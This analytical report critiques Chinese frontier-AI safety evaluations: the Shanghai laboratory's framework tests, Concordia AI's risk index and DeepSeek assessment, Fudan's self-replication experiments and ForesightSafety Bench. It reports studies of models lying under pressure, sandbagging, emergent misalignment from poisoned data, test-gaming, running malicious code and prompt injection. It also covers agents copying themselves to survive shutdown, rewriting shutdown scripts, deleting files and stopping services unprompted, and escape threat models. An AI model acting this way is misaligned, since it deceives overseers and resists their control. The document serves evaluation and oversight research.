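The July 2025 tests in biology and chemistry covered three tasks. The first asked models to find the errors in biological laboratory procedures. The other two tested hazardous knowledge and reasoning, one in biology and one in chemistry, and whether the models would refuse improper requests for such information. The first task matters most for misuse because troubleshooting may be what most limits a novice.

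None of these tasks measures uplift. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they lack thorough uplift studies in some areas and rely on benchmarks instead. This helps explain why the 2025 result was so inconclusive.

The laboratory has published no biological or chemical results for the newer models in version 1.5, which is the largest gap in the programme. It had good reason to return to this area first, because the 2025 result is unresolved and newer models are generally more capable.

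### Persuading people and persuading machines

In the 2025 persuasion tests, models talked with people about nine controversial topics and tried to shift their opinions in a chosen direction. More capable models were generally more persuasive, while weaker ones more often left people more convinced of their original view. The tests measured changes in human opinion, so they provide fairly direct evidence for the yellow zone.

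In version 1.5, the target was another AI model. The ten newer models shifted its opinion in the desired direction in 82 to 99 per cent of conversations. When they tried to change its vote, they succeeded in 65 to 94 per cent of cases. ByteDance's Doubao had the lowest success rate on opinions and the highest on votes, so the two tasks do not seem to measure a single skill.

The high success rates are weak evidence of how easily people can be persuaded. Any shift in the intended direction counts as a success, however small, and version 1.5 gives no figure for how far the target's opinion drifts when nobody is trying to persuade it. The researchers conclude that language models are too compliant and give way easily to pressure, which, if true, makes them poor stand-ins for sceptical voters.

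The laboratory also used 9,566 records of human behaviour to train two small Qwen models to resist persuasion. It reports that the average shift in the smaller model's opinions fell by 62 per cent, although the individual results in its table give a figure nearer 60. This training could help protect AI agents from manipulation by other agents, but it does not protect people talking to a persuasive model.

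### Lying under pressure and learning to lie

In these tests, a model lies when it contradicts what it appears to believe. The researchers tested for this in 2025 with a benchmark called MASK. They asked models a question neutrally to establish their beliefs, then pressed them to give a different answer. About 83 per cent did so. Larger and more capable models were not reliably more honest.

That result is hard to reconcile with a green zone for most models. Lying when a user pushes for it is much less serious than scheming against human control, which may be why the researchers were not more alarmed. But they published no threshold, so readers cannot tell how much dishonesty would have put a model in the yellow zone.

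The 2025 report also examined sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test. The researchers recorded each model's normal score on a general-knowledge exam and then told it to aim for a particular lower score. Models that were better at reasoning and following instructions were also better at hitting the target. The experiment shows that capable models can hide their abilities when told to, but it provides little evidence that they would do so unprompted.

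Version 1.5 examines how models become dishonest. The researchers retrained four open-weight models on wrong answers in mathematics, coding and medicine, and the models became more dishonest on unrelated questions, an effect known as emergent misalignment. Subtle errors often had as large an effect as obvious ones. This matters to developers because plausible mistakes are much harder to filter out of training data than absurd ones.

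The researchers then tested how little bad data it took to make the models more dishonest. They mixed wrong medical answers into a fixed amount of clean training data, at levels from 50 per cent down to 1 per cent. The effect shrank as the data became cleaner, but at 1 per cent, dishonesty was still about 30 percentage points above the original level for Alibaba's Qwen3-235B and 24 points above it for ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B.

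The published increases are relative to the original model, before any retraining. Retraining can make a model behave less safely even when the data are harmless, so the 1 per cent of bad data may not have caused the whole increase. The right comparison is with the experiment's control group, which was trained on clean data alone, but the discussion of the results does not use it.

Version 1.5 describes data cleaning as "effective" in its change log but insufficient in its main text, which fits the results better. In a related experiment, models became more dishonest after training on conversations that biased users had liked, even though nobody intended to teach them to lie. However, the users were simulated, and real people's preferences are less consistent.

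### Agents that change their own memory and tools

In its 2025 experiments on "uncontrolled AI research", the laboratory tested whether models behaved differently when they believed that nobody was watching. The researchers told models that they were either under evaluation or in ordinary deployment, and compared how often the models complied with harmful requests. Most models behaved much the same in both cases, while some advanced reasoning models showed a moderate difference. Despite the category's name, the experiments did not test whether a model could carry out AI research without supervision, a capability that some foreign developers do test for.

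The green zone rating for this area is therefore no evidence that a model is unable to speed up AI development. It is also only limited evidence of good behaviour, because a model that recognised both situations as tests would behave the same way in each and pass.

Version 1.5 examines whether agents become less safe as they learn from experience. In one experiment, the researchers gave 11 models a record of past actions and the feedback on those actions, then set them a new task. An agent praised for generous refunds, for instance, might start to offer unauthorised ones. With the record, GPT-5.2's rate of unsafe responses rose from 40 to 100 per cent in sales and from zero to 100 per cent in customer service. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no unsafe responses with or without the record.

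There were only 40 cases, apparently ten in each of four fields, so a change of ten percentage points in one field represents a single case. Increases from zero to 100 per cent are still convincing with so few cases, but smaller changes are not. The researchers write that a safety reminder made two models behave worse in sales, but each model failed in only two more cases. Because the experiment used prepared records, it shows how models respond to a misleading memory, but not how often an agent would build up such a memory in ordinary work.

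The experiments on tools are stronger, at least where the samples are larger. In 25 cases, agents made a tool and later had the chance to reuse it on a sensitive task, with unsafe results in 24 to 56 per cent of cases. In another 371 cases, agents looked for software online and came across code that the researchers had made malicious. They went ahead and used it in 82 to 95 per cent of cases. The researchers then added a reminder to treat outside code as potentially unsafe, with very uneven results:

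| Model | Used malicious code | With a safety reminder |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro | 95% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86% | 3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84% | 21% |
| GLM-4.7 | 93% | 60% |
| Qwen3-max | 94% | 65% |
| Kimi-K2 | 88% | 87% |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 89% | 89% |

Liu and colleagues conclude that such reminders offer only superficial protection. That is fair for the Chinese models in this experiment, all of which still used the malicious code at least 60 per cent of the time. But for the leading models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, a few sentences of warning prevented most of the failures. This difference matters to anyone choosing a model to run an agent, yet the report gives it little attention.

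The last experiment in this group involved OpenClaw agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Over 48 hours, the agents read posts and could rewrite the files that governed their own behaviour. The researchers took one file that an agent running on MiniMax-M2.1 had rewritten, gave it to four models and tried 30 attacks on them using instructions hidden in web pages. The attacks succeeded less often than before, and for Qwen3-32B the success rate fell from 53 to 33 per cent.

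The researchers conclude that this kind of self-modification preserves safety. One agent's file from a two-day experiment cannot support such a general claim, and for two of the four models the improvement was only one attack out of 30. The forum also contained an unusual amount of discussion about security, so the agent may have picked up good advice there, and a forum full of bad advice might have had the opposite effect.

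### Does the self-replication test measure a tendency?

In the 2025 self-replication test, an agent managed a service on a cluster of computers and had to cope with rising demand. Nobody told it to copy itself, but starting more copies was one way to do the job. Version 1.5 adds a threat: an automatic process keeps shutting copies down. The researchers record four milestones:

1. The agent notices that the number of copies is falling.
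2. It decides to counteract the loss.
3. It starts at least one new copy.
4. It sets up a separate service that the automatic process does not shut down.

Most models reached the second milestone every time, and many reached the third. The fourth was much harder, and 14 of the 21 model variants never reached it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded in 70 per cent of runs without extended thinking and 40 per cent with it, DeepSeek-V3 in 50 per cent and Claude Sonnet 4 in 40 per cent. The rates are all multiples of ten per cent, which suggests about ten runs for each variant. All 21 variants came from the 2025 report, so version 1.5 has no self-replication results for GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or the other newer models.

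The experiment is poor evidence of a spontaneous tendency to replicate, because the researchers told the agent that its main mission was to keep its service available, warned that copies might disappear and said that it "must take appropriate measures". They call the fourth milestone "task completion". An agent that reaches it has followed orders competently, and one that fails may be just as inclined to preserve itself but lack the skill. A better propensity evaluation would use the same cluster and threat but omit the order to keep the service running.

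Some other measurements are more informative about tendencies. The researchers counted how often an agent aimed for more than three copies, which Claude Sonnet 4 did in 90 per cent of runs and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 80 per cent. An agent that keeps making copies after it has solved the problem is using resources that nobody asked it to take. In variations on the 2025 test, the threat of a shutdown also led some models to try to replicate even though they had been told not to. Such disobedience is closer to the behaviour people worry about.

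There is also some doubt about what the agents copied. The laboratory's definition of self-replication includes copying the model's weights. But according to the 2025 report, the laboratory accessed all closed models, and the DeepSeek models, through their developers' or suppliers' online services, so those models' weights were never on its cluster. Any "copy" that Claude or DeepSeek started there must have been a second copy of the agent software, connected to the same remote model. Of the seven variants that reached the fourth milestone, only Qwen3-32B, which succeeded in one run out of ten, ran on the laboratory's own machines.

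Even for locally run models, the cluster handled much of the task, and the agent did not have to find a computer, pay for it or get past anyone's security. The experiment therefore shows that models can use ordinary cloud-management tools to keep a service running when told to do so, but not that they could escape from a developer's control.

The change log is also confusing. In it, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's "Operation Recovery" (OR) rate rises from zero to 70 per cent under threat, which sounds like an achievement. But in the main text OR stands for the rate of overuse, which is a warning sign.

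### Can outsiders check the results?

The laboratory publishes enough detail for outsiders to find many of these problems. It prints the full instructions for the self-replication task, and the PACEbench paper lists every environment and the number of attempts and steps allowed. AI45Lab also links to two tools on GitHub: DeepSafe, which combines more than 25 safety datasets and includes benchmarks from the framework tests, and DeepScan, which helps diagnose why a model fails. The laboratory ran its 2025 CyBench tests on Inspect, free software from Britain's AI Security Institute, so foreign evaluators would already know part of the set-up.

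Other results are harder to check. Version 1.5 leaves out the detailed prompts for the malicious-code experiment. In the memory and tool tests, the researchers used Gemini-2.5-Pro to judge which responses were unsafe, and they report no comparison with human judgements. This is a particular concern because one of the models it graded was a newer Gemini model.

AI45Lab's *Safety Report*, the public summary of version 1.5, is no substitute for the full technical report. It scores categories such as bias and jailbreak resistance, not the full report's five areas, and concludes that "the model" meets its safety thresholds without naming the model. A note describes the benchmark data as illustrative, but a policymaker who read only that page could easily take the figures for test results.

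Another evaluator could check the disputed firewall result fairly easily, because the three firewalls are open source and both MiniMax-M2.1 and CAI are openly available. The evaluator could repeat the test with many more than five attempts, using both CAI and a stronger agent. If MiniMax-M2.1 got through again, the laboratory would need to correct its text and reconsider whether cyber offence still belongs in the green zone.

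## What do Concordia AI's monitoring reports measure?

The Shanghai laboratory's two rounds of testing were seven months apart and used mostly different tests, so they are a poor guide to whether models are becoming more dangerous. To track this, Concordia AI launched a public website, the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, in late 2025, along with a first report for the third quarter of that year. The platform covered 15 leading developers from China and abroad, including DeepSeek, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. It scored their models on cyber offence, biology, chemistry and loss of control.

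Concordia AI argued that the existing evidence could not show a trend. Developers assess their own models in different ways, without independent checks, and outside evaluators tend to examine a model only once. If one organisation runs the same tests on every developer's models, readers can compare developers and track each one over time.

### How the Risk Index combines two scores

The Risk Index is calculated from a Capability Score and a Safety Score. Both come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a marking scheme. The capability benchmarks test skills that an attacker could use, such as exploiting a software flaw or working out why a biological procedure failed. The safety benchmarks test how the model behaves, such as how often it refuses harmful requests. A higher Capability Score raises a model's Risk Index, and a higher Safety Score lowers it.

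How much a good Safety Score should lower a model's estimated risk is a matter of judgement, and the choice can reverse a ranking. The table below compares two imaginary models using an invented formula that multiplies capability by the share of risk remaining after allowing for safety. A perfect Safety Score removes all of the risk in the third row but only half in the last row.

| | Model A | Model B |
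|---|---|---|
| Capability Score | 80 | 50 |
| Safety Score | 90 | 60 |
| Index if safety counts in full | 80 × (1 − 0.90) = 8 | 50 × (1 − 0.60) = 20 |
| Index if safety counts by half | 80 × (1 − 0.45) = 44 | 50 × (1 − 0.30) = 35 |

Model B looks more than twice as risky as Model A if safety gets full credit, but less risky than Model A if safety gets half credit. Full credit is reasonable for a model that a company hosts and monitors, because most users will encounter its refusals, but an open-weight model should get much less because a skilled user can remove them. The two kinds of model therefore need different weights for safety, and no experiment can settle exactly what those weights should be.

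Concordia AI also compares models without using weights. It places a model on the "Risk Pareto Frontier" if no other model has both a higher Capability Score and a lower Safety Score. Models A and B would both be on the frontier, because A is more capable and B is less safe. A third model with a Capability Score of 45 and a Safety Score of 70 would not, because B is both more capable and less safe. The frontier identifies models that deserve attention but does not rank them, and it always includes the most capable model, however high that model's Safety Score is.

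The Risk Index also covers only part of what reviewers are meant to consider under the Shanghai framework. It reflects a model's enabling capabilities and some of its safeguards, but not the deployment environment or the threat source. A high index therefore justifies investigating a model further but is not enough to put it in the yellow zone.

### The first report found records in all four areas

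Over the year to the third quarter of 2025, the highest index that any model had reached rose by 31 per cent in cyber offence, 38 per cent in biology, 17 per cent in chemistry and 50 per cent in loss of control. Concordia AI had no earlier edition to compare with, so it compared older and newer models, apparently scored in the same way. The rises therefore probably reflect real differences between the models.

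These rises, however, are in the highest index recorded so far, which cannot fall even if every developer makes its next model safer. That makes sense for open-weight models, which remain available for good, but less sense for closed models, which a company can withdraw. The record in each area also depends on a single model, so one careless developer can raise it while the rest improve. Because the index has no natural unit, a rise of 50 per cent does not mean that a catastrophe has become 50 per cent more likely.

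The individual benchmarks are easier to interpret. In cyber offence, the best scores rose on all three tests that Concordia AI highlighted:

| Test | What it covers | Best score a year earlier | Best score in the report | Relative rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Cyber | Knowledge useful in cyberattacks | 68.9 | 88.0 | 28% |
| CyberSecEval2-VulnerabilityExploit | Exploiting software flaws | 55.4 | 91.7 | 66% |
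| CyBench | Hacking puzzles | 25.0 | 40.0 | 60% |

The best models' cyber skills had improved by just over a quarter or by about two-thirds, depending on the test. Anyone who combines these results into one score has to decide which matters most. CyBench is probably the best guide to practical skill, because a model has to complete a break-in to earn a point. Models also still had the most room to improve on CyBench.

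Four models, including OpenAI's o4-mini, beat human experts at troubleshooting biological protocols on a test called BioLP-Bench. Two models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning switched on, beat them at planning cloning experiments. On questions about DNA and protein sequences, GPT-5 scored 71.5 against the human score of 79. Like the Shanghai laboratory's biology tests, these tests do not measure uplift. Models improved more slowly in chemistry, and they differed little in their knowledge of chemical weapons.

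Safeguards were weak across much of the field:

| Test | What it measures | Better results | Worse results |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciKnowEval | Refusing harmful biology questions | 40% of models refused more than 80% | 35% refused fewer than half |
| SOSBench-Bio | Refusing harmful biology questions | 15% of models refused more than 80% | 35% refused fewer than 20% |
| SOSBench-Chem | Refusing harmful chemistry questions | 30% of models refused more than 80% | 25% refused fewer than 40% |
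| StrongReject | Resisting 31 jailbreak methods, which are tricks for getting round refusals | 40% of models scored above 80 | 20% scored below 60 |
| MASK | Honesty | Four models scored above 80 | 30% scored below 50 |

The first two rows show how much results depend on the choice of test. Both tests measure refusals of harmful biology questions, yet 40 per cent of models did well on one and only 15 per cent on the other. How careful a developer looks could therefore depend on which test counted for more in its Safety Score.

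The choice of test matters even more for loss of control. Concordia AI treats honesty as an early warning sign because a dishonest model may misrepresent its abilities, actions or intentions. This is a sensible reason to measure honesty, but it leaves the tests for loss of control further from the feared outcome than those in any other area, and this is also the area where the index rose most. The Shanghai laboratory also used MASK, so its similar findings are only partly independent confirmation.

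Reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, had much higher Capability Scores than other models but about the same Safety Scores. Most of the models on the Risk Pareto Frontier were reasoning models, but this adds little to the first finding, since a group of models that is more capable and about as safe will tend to make up most of the frontier.

### How did Chinese and American models compare?

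Results in the first report did not divide neatly by country. OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models had low risk indices in all four areas throughout the year, and they were the only families that consistently scored above 80 for resisting jailbreaks. They were also among the most capable models, so their low indices were due to their safety behaviour. By contrast, loss-of-control risk rose sharply for Grok, made by the American company xAI.

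Among the Chinese model families, DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and MiniMax had early spikes in cyber offence, biological and chemical risk, followed by declines. Newer models are seldom less capable than the ones they replace, so the declines probably came from better refusals. Tencent's Hunyuan was an exception, with a steep rise in biological risk.

Concordia AI also compared open-weight and closed models, a division that partly overlaps with nationality. The strongest models were mostly closed. Across the wider field, the two groups had similar levels of capability and safety, except in biology, where open-weight models scored notably lower. But the comparison probably overstates the safety of open-weight models, because a skilled user can get around their refusals after downloading them.

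### Did the risk really rise severalfold in 2026?

In May 2026, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported that the trends had diverged by the first quarter of the year, with safeguards against misuse improving and safety on loss of control stagnating. One plausible explanation is that developers know how to train a model to refuse dangerous questions and can check the result quickly. Honesty and obedience to oversight are harder to define, and a model that recognises a test can pass it without behaving any better outside the test.

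Risk grows if models become more capable while their safety stays the same. In the invented formula, suppose Model B's Safety Score stays at 60 while its capability rises from 50 to 75. With full credit for safety, its index rises by half, from 20 to 30, even though the model behaves no worse than before.

The improvement in misuse safeguards also warrants some caution, because developers can obtain the public benchmarks and train their models on similar questions. A model may then reliably refuse requests with familiar wording but still comply when someone tries a new approach.

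Concordia AI launched version 2.0 of the platform on 19 July 2026 at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. Frontier risk monitoring was one of three themes at a safety forum at the conference that morning, according to Sina Tech's *多份AI安全治理成果在上海集中发布* (2026). On 12 August, Concordia AI announced that risk indices had risen severalfold and that multiple models had crossed a key threshold.

This is a far bigger change than the rises of 17 to 50 per cent in the first report, and it came with a new version of the platform. Some of the rise is surely real, since the models of mid-2026 were much stronger than those of 2025, and in the same month Z.AI held back the weights of GLM-5.3 because of the risk of misuse. But a change of method alone can also produce a severalfold rise. If an evaluator adds stronger jailbreaks to its safety tests and Model A's Safety Score drops from 90 to 40, then with full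 credit for safety, its index rises sixfold, from 8 to 48, even though the model hasn't changed.

Models usually score lower on harder capability tests, so the indices should have fallen if version 2.0 had only replaced old tests with harder ones. Their severalfold rise suggests some mixture of stronger models, stricter safety tests and a new scale.

The number of models over the threshold also does not show whether the models or the scoring method caused the rise. A fluke is less likely when several models cross together, but a new scale would also move several at once. The best way to separate the causes is to score the 2025 models again under version 2.0. The difference between their old and new indices would show the effect of the method, and any remaining gap between them and the 2026 models would come from the models themselves. Without that comparison, it would be a mistake to treat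 the August figure and the earlier percentages as a single rising trend.

The newsletter listed no further monitoring reports through the end of October 2026, so there is only one set of results under the new version, which is not enough to judge a trend.

### Public tests wear out

A benchmark stops being useful once the best models answer nearly everything correctly. On the software-exploitation test in the first report, the top score had risen by 36.3 points in a year and was 8.3 points below the maximum. At that pace, it would reach the maximum in under three months. After that, the best models could improve without scoring higher, and the index might level off while the danger kept growing. To avoid this, Concordia AI has to replace tests that have become too easy, but each replacement makes it harder to compare successive reports.

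Public questions can also leak into a model's training data. The American company Gray Swan deals with this by writing its own benchmarks and keeping the questions private. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* also reports rates, which are easier to understand than an index and do not require anyone to choose weights. For example, it gives a 6.2 per cent chance that a single jailbreak attempt will get past the safeguards on biological weapons in Google's Gemini 4 Neon. But outsiders cannot repeat Gray Swan's tests without the questions, whereas any competent laboratory can rerun the public benchmarks that Concordia AI uses and challenge its results.

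Concordia AI addresses such criticisms most fully in a separate study, which DeepSeek commissioned and which covers a single model. For the *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), published in November, the testers checked whether benchmark questions had leaked. They also read the logs for signs that the model had recognised a test, refused a capability task or found an unintended way to the answer.

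The checks found that the model often recognised it was being tested on two well-known benchmarks, Agentic-Misalignment and Shutdown-Resistance, and Concordia AI advises care in interpreting those results. The model also showed some tendency to search for the answers or exploit weaknesses in the test environment, although it rarely found an exact shortcut. Concordia AI deserves credit for publishing these problems, but they could affect any model on the monitoring platform, and reading logs this carefully for 15 developers would take far more work than for one.

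### What a test from outside can miss

The DeepSeek assessment also shows how far a Safety Score can fall under adaptive jailbreaks, in which the attacker changes tactics in response to what the model does. In Concordia AI's tests, these attacks lowered the model's safety performance by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, depending on the risk area, so the invented 50-point drop for Model A is quite realistic. An index based on ordinary harmful questions would not capture most of this weakness.

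Guardrails, the protections an operator can add around a model, recovered between 18.2 and 47.3 points under attack, with the largest gain in biology. They also reduced how often the model rewrote the shutdown script to keep itself running, from 40 to 12 per cent of relevant cases. These figures may come from one of the benchmarks on which the model often recognised that it was being tested, so they may not show how it behaves in ordinary use.

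The model therefore needs at least two safety scores, one for DeepSeek's service, which has guardrails, and one for the weights without them. With guardrails on, the model was at least as safe as comparable open-weight models.

A third score is missing, for what the model would do after hostile retraining. Concordia AI's black-box tests could not measure this, because the testers only sent the model inputs through its API and studied the outputs, without examining or altering the model itself. Yet the open-weight framework that Concordia AI published with Z.AI in the same month calls for developers to measure this before release. An evaluator with enough computing power could download DeepSeek's weights and attempt the test.

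Outside testers do not have that option with closed models, and they cannot see systems that a company has not released. The American evaluator METR, however, studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for a risk report in the first half of 2026. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the companies also shared unpublished information, including how they used those models internally. Concordia AI's platform scores models after release, so it is unlikely to catch a danger that first appears inside a company.

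### Can Concordia AI grade its own clients?

DeepSeek paid for the November assessment, but Concordia AI says its own staff designed the tests, ran them and interpreted the results. It also says that DeepSeek could not review, revise or veto the findings, and that the two sides agreed in advance on a fee that did not depend on the outcome. These are good rules, and they address the simplest worry, that a client could pay for a better result or suppress a bad one.

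The findings do not seem to favour the client either. Besides the weakness to jailbreaks and the rewritten shutdown scripts, Concordia AI reports that the model can help users find and exploit software flaws and that it beats human baselines on some biology tests. It avoids persuading people on harmful topics much more often than its predecessor did, but still clearly less often than the other models. The main reassuring conclusion is that its dangerous capabilities remain below those of the best open-weight and closed models in all five areas tested (the platform's four plus harmful manipulation). It also could not carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. These results are only partly flattering to DeepSeek, which presumably wants its model to look strong as well as safe.

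Concordia AI cites black-box testing as evidence of independence, but this is a weaker argument. A tester's independence depends on who can influence its work, and limited access mainly reduces what it can find. METR had much closer access to the companies' models. Such access may create its own pressures, but it also lets an evaluator check claims that an outsider has to take on trust.

The contract rules also don't cover the wider relationship between Concordia AI and DeepSeek, including any hope of further commissions. Concordia AI also has ties to Z.AI, one of the companies it used for comparison. Weibing Wang, Yuan Cheng and Brian Tse, three of the five people who wrote the DeepSeek assessment, also contributed to the open-weight framework that Tse and colleagues wrote with three people from Z.AI. The assessment compared DeepSeek's model with Z.AI's GLM 5.3, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 and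 OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol, so they were judging a paying client's model against one from a recent co-author's employer. There is no sign that these ties affected the results, but the rules about DeepSeek's role don't address them.

Concordia AI also points to its experience. In 2026 the European AI Office, which oversees the EU's rules for general-purpose models, chose it as one of 20 organisations for a workshop on how qualified and independent outside evaluators should be. Experience in evaluating such models was among the selection criteria, so the invitation is some evidence of competence, but it doesn't show that Concordia AI is independent.

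Because the platform relies on public benchmarks, anyone who suspects that Concordia AI has favoured a client can run the same benchmarks on the same model, at least while the developer still offers it, and compare the scores. The choice of benchmarks and weights is harder to check this way, because two honest evaluators could choose differently. A developer's index would be more convincing if Concordia AI published it under several reasonable weightings, along with a list of the developers that had paid it.

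## What have Chinese universities and institutes found about loss of control?

Concordia AI's loss-of-control index relies on honesty tests, which are only distantly related to an AI system escaping its operators' control. Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai tested a more closely related ability, whether an AI agent could make a working copy of itself. An agent with copies on other machines is harder to shut down. In December 2024, the researchers announced that agents built on two ordinary open-weight models could already copy themselves.

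### The Fudan self-replication experiments

In *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2024) tested Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's 72-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5. They built each model into an agent that could plan several steps ahead, type commands and read the results. Then they told it to replicate itself on the local device and did not intervene. They counted a trial as a success if a second copy, with its own language model and agent program, was running separately at the end.

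The Qwen agent succeeded in nine of ten trials and the Llama agent in five. Neither ever refused. In one failed trial, an agent shut down its own language model because of a suspected conflict between two programs. In three others, the Llama agent never worked out what copying itself involved. Both agents could clearly do the task, but with so few trials their true success rates are uncertain. Nine successes in ten are compatible with a long-run rate of about 55 to nearly 100 per cent, and five in ten with 19 to 81 per cent.

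In March 2025 the group extended the work to 32 models from nine families (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*). Three of the models came from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which left its own models out of its framework tests.

The new task was harder. The agent ran in a container, a sealed-off environment that behaves like a separate computer. It had to log in to a service, request a second container, move its weights and code there, install any missing software and start the copy. A researcher then sent the copy a greeting to check that it responded. Larger models had two hours and smaller ones had 40 minutes.

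Eleven of the 32 systems succeeded at least once in ten trials. Pan and colleagues report the highest success rate, 70 per cent, for a large Mistral model and a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters. A Qwen model with 14 billion parameters, small enough to run on a good personal computer, succeeded in 30 per cent of trials. The paper is careless in places (its discussion section counts nine successful systems, not 11), but the main result doesn't depend on the exact number.

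Success rates rose with general ability. Their correlation with scores on LiveBench, a broad public test of language models, was 0.69, and no model with an average score below 39 succeeded. A model therefore seems able to copy itself once it is generally good at operating a computer. All 32 models date from before February 2025, and much stronger ones have since replaced them. Even at the time, the count of 11 successful models may have been too low, because ten trials can miss a model that succeeds only occasionally.

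Both papers avoid a flaw in the Shanghai laboratory's self-replication test, where many of the "copies" depended on a model running on somebody else's computers. The Fudan researchers chose open-weight models for this reason, so each copy had its own language model and did not need the original.

### Had the models crossed a red line?

The red line in the 2024 title comes from an international statement by Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Andrew Yao and others, not from the Shanghai framework. The statement rules out systems that could copy or improve themselves without explicit human approval and help. In the Fudan experiments, people told the agents to copy themselves, so the agents had approval, and in 2025 they also had login details. But the statement concerns what systems are able to do, and an agent that can copy itself when told to can presumably also do so unprompted. The title's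 claim is defensible on that reading.

Pan and colleagues warned that AI systems would take over more devices, "form an AI species" and collude against people. Their experiments provide little support for that, because copying files on a machine an AI system already controls is very different from escaping and surviving elsewhere.

To escape, an agent would have to buy or steal computing power, get its weights past the developer's security, and keep the copy running after somebody noticed. The Fudan agents had to do none of this. Their weights were in a local folder, next to a script for starting the language model, and nobody tried to stop the copy. A person who knew the system could have done the same with a few commands.

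METR's older threat model, which Pan and colleagues describe in their review of earlier work, covers much more. In that model, an agent first makes money, for instance through freelance work or cybercrime, and buys computing power. It then installs itself on new machines, and it must also change its approach when a strategy fails.

Britain's AI Security Institute breaks the problem down in a similar way with its benchmark, RepliBench, which tests the separate skills an agent would need to spread across the internet. According to the institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, the five best models were strongest at the early stages, obtaining computing power and money. They struggled to copy themselves on to the computers and keep access to them.

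| Stage | Pan and colleagues, 2024 | Pan and colleagues, 2025 | RepliBench, late 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting a computer | Not needed, as the copy ran on the same machine | Login details supplied | Among the models' best skills |
| Installing a working copy | Up to 90% success | Up to 70% success | A weak point |
| Keeping the copy running | One case in which researchers had set up a shutdown trigger | One run, under orders to avoid shutdown | A weak point |

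In the middle row, some of the best models of late 2025 struggled at a stage that a much smaller model had passed in Fudan's test, most likely because the British tasks were harder and supplied less of what the agent needed. The institute warns that even a perfect score would not prove that a model could replicate in the real world, or that it would try. In its full report, the institute judged that models were unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions, according to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report*. That judgement is now a year old, and models have improved a good deal since.

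Pan and colleagues answered some of these objections in the 2025 paper. They argue that obtaining resources and replicating are separate abilities, so it makes sense to test replication while supplying the resources. They add that people increasingly give agents access to other devices, and that an agent may find login details in files it reads. This is a good defence of the experiment and a realistic account of how people use agents, but in making it they concede that the experiment tested only one of the abilities involved.

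Their other reply is that a model needs no tendency to replicate, because a malicious person could order it to. That is true, but the danger is then one of misuse. Someone who wants a hundred copies of an open-weight model can already download and start them without the model's help. Self-copying would add most to the danger if the agent also found machines to run on, broke into them or kept spreading after the person lost interest, and the experiments tested none of that.

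### Did any agent copy itself unprompted?

The 2025 paper describes one case in which an agent running on Qwen 2.5 copied itself to another server without an explicit order. The researchers had asked it to read a notice about a system upgrade, which revealed that they would permanently shut down the old version.

However, they had also told it to "maintain the system's persistent operation" during the upgrade. Making a copy was a reasonable way to follow that instruction, so the result is weak evidence that the agent would try to survive without being told to. The Shanghai laboratory's test has the same weakness. Pan and colleagues describe a single trial and give no success rate. In another experiment, which they ran once, they told the agent outright to prevent anyone from stopping it, and it did.

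A less dramatic experiment is more worrying, because it suggests that an agent can do serious damage without leaving the machine it works on. The researchers made the target machine harder to use, for example by filling its disk or occupying the network connections that the copy needed. The agent deleted existing files and shut down other services to make room, although nobody had told it to do either.

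### Why had OpenAI and Google found less?

OpenAI and Google DeepMind had reported that their models failed at most replication tasks, although those models were generally stronger than the ones Fudan tested. Pan and colleagues concluded that the companies had not got their models to show their full abilities. They may be partly right, but the companies published too little about their agents for outsiders to check. Fudan's paper describes its own agent in detail, which makes the experiment much easier to repeat.

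But the companies had set different tasks from Fudan's. One of OpenAI's tasks required a model to write a web server that checked users' identity over the Bitcoin network, and one of DeepMind's required it to install another company's model on a rented cloud machine. A Fudan agent only had to find and run software that already worked on its own machine. Its success doesn't show that OpenAI's model would have passed OpenAI's test with a better agent.

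The group's 2025 paper calls its agent generic and says it has no special features for dangerous tasks. But the project's website, Fudan University's *Breaking the Wall of AI Self-Replication*, calls the agent "optimized" and presents it as a new technique for drawing out abilities. If the website is right, part of the gap between Fudan and the American companies reflects the effort that went into the agent. The result would still be useful, because a real attacker could make the same effort.

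According to the website, Forbes and The Independent covered the work, and the group discussed replication risks with DeepMind and Anthropic around the 2025 Paris summit. The website also promotes self-replicating AI as a breakthrough that could help with planetary exploration, which is an odd claim to make alongside a warning about existential risk.

### ForesightSafety Bench

The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance has tested models for a much broader range of risks. In February, Tong, Zhao and colleagues (2026) published *ForesightSafety Bench*, a set of tests covering 94 kinds of risk, which they had used on 22 Chinese and foreign models. Many of them also work at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and Zeng Yi, the institute's director, is one of the two corresponding authors. They have released the benchmark on GitHub.

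| Part of the benchmark | Kinds of risk | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful content | 30 | Privacy, hate, illegal activity |
| Risky behaviour by agents | 5 | Cheating on a task, ignoring an order to stop |
| Robots, science, social behaviour and the environment | 28 | Dangerous chemistry, deception, pollution |
| Catastrophic and existential risks | 7 | Power-seeking, self-replication, mass harm |
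| Eight industries | 24 | Bad financial or medical advice |

More than half of the 94 concern harmful content or particular industries. The claimed total of tens of thousands of data points includes the models' results as well as the questions. Some of the sets are small. There are only 140 specially written cases for social behaviour, compared with 3,403 scenarios for robots.

The set on catastrophic risks seems to have about 590 questions, judging from the published percentages. Almost all the scores for self-replication and power-seeking are multiples of 3.33, which suggests that each topic has 30 questions, so one answer would move a model's score by more than three points.

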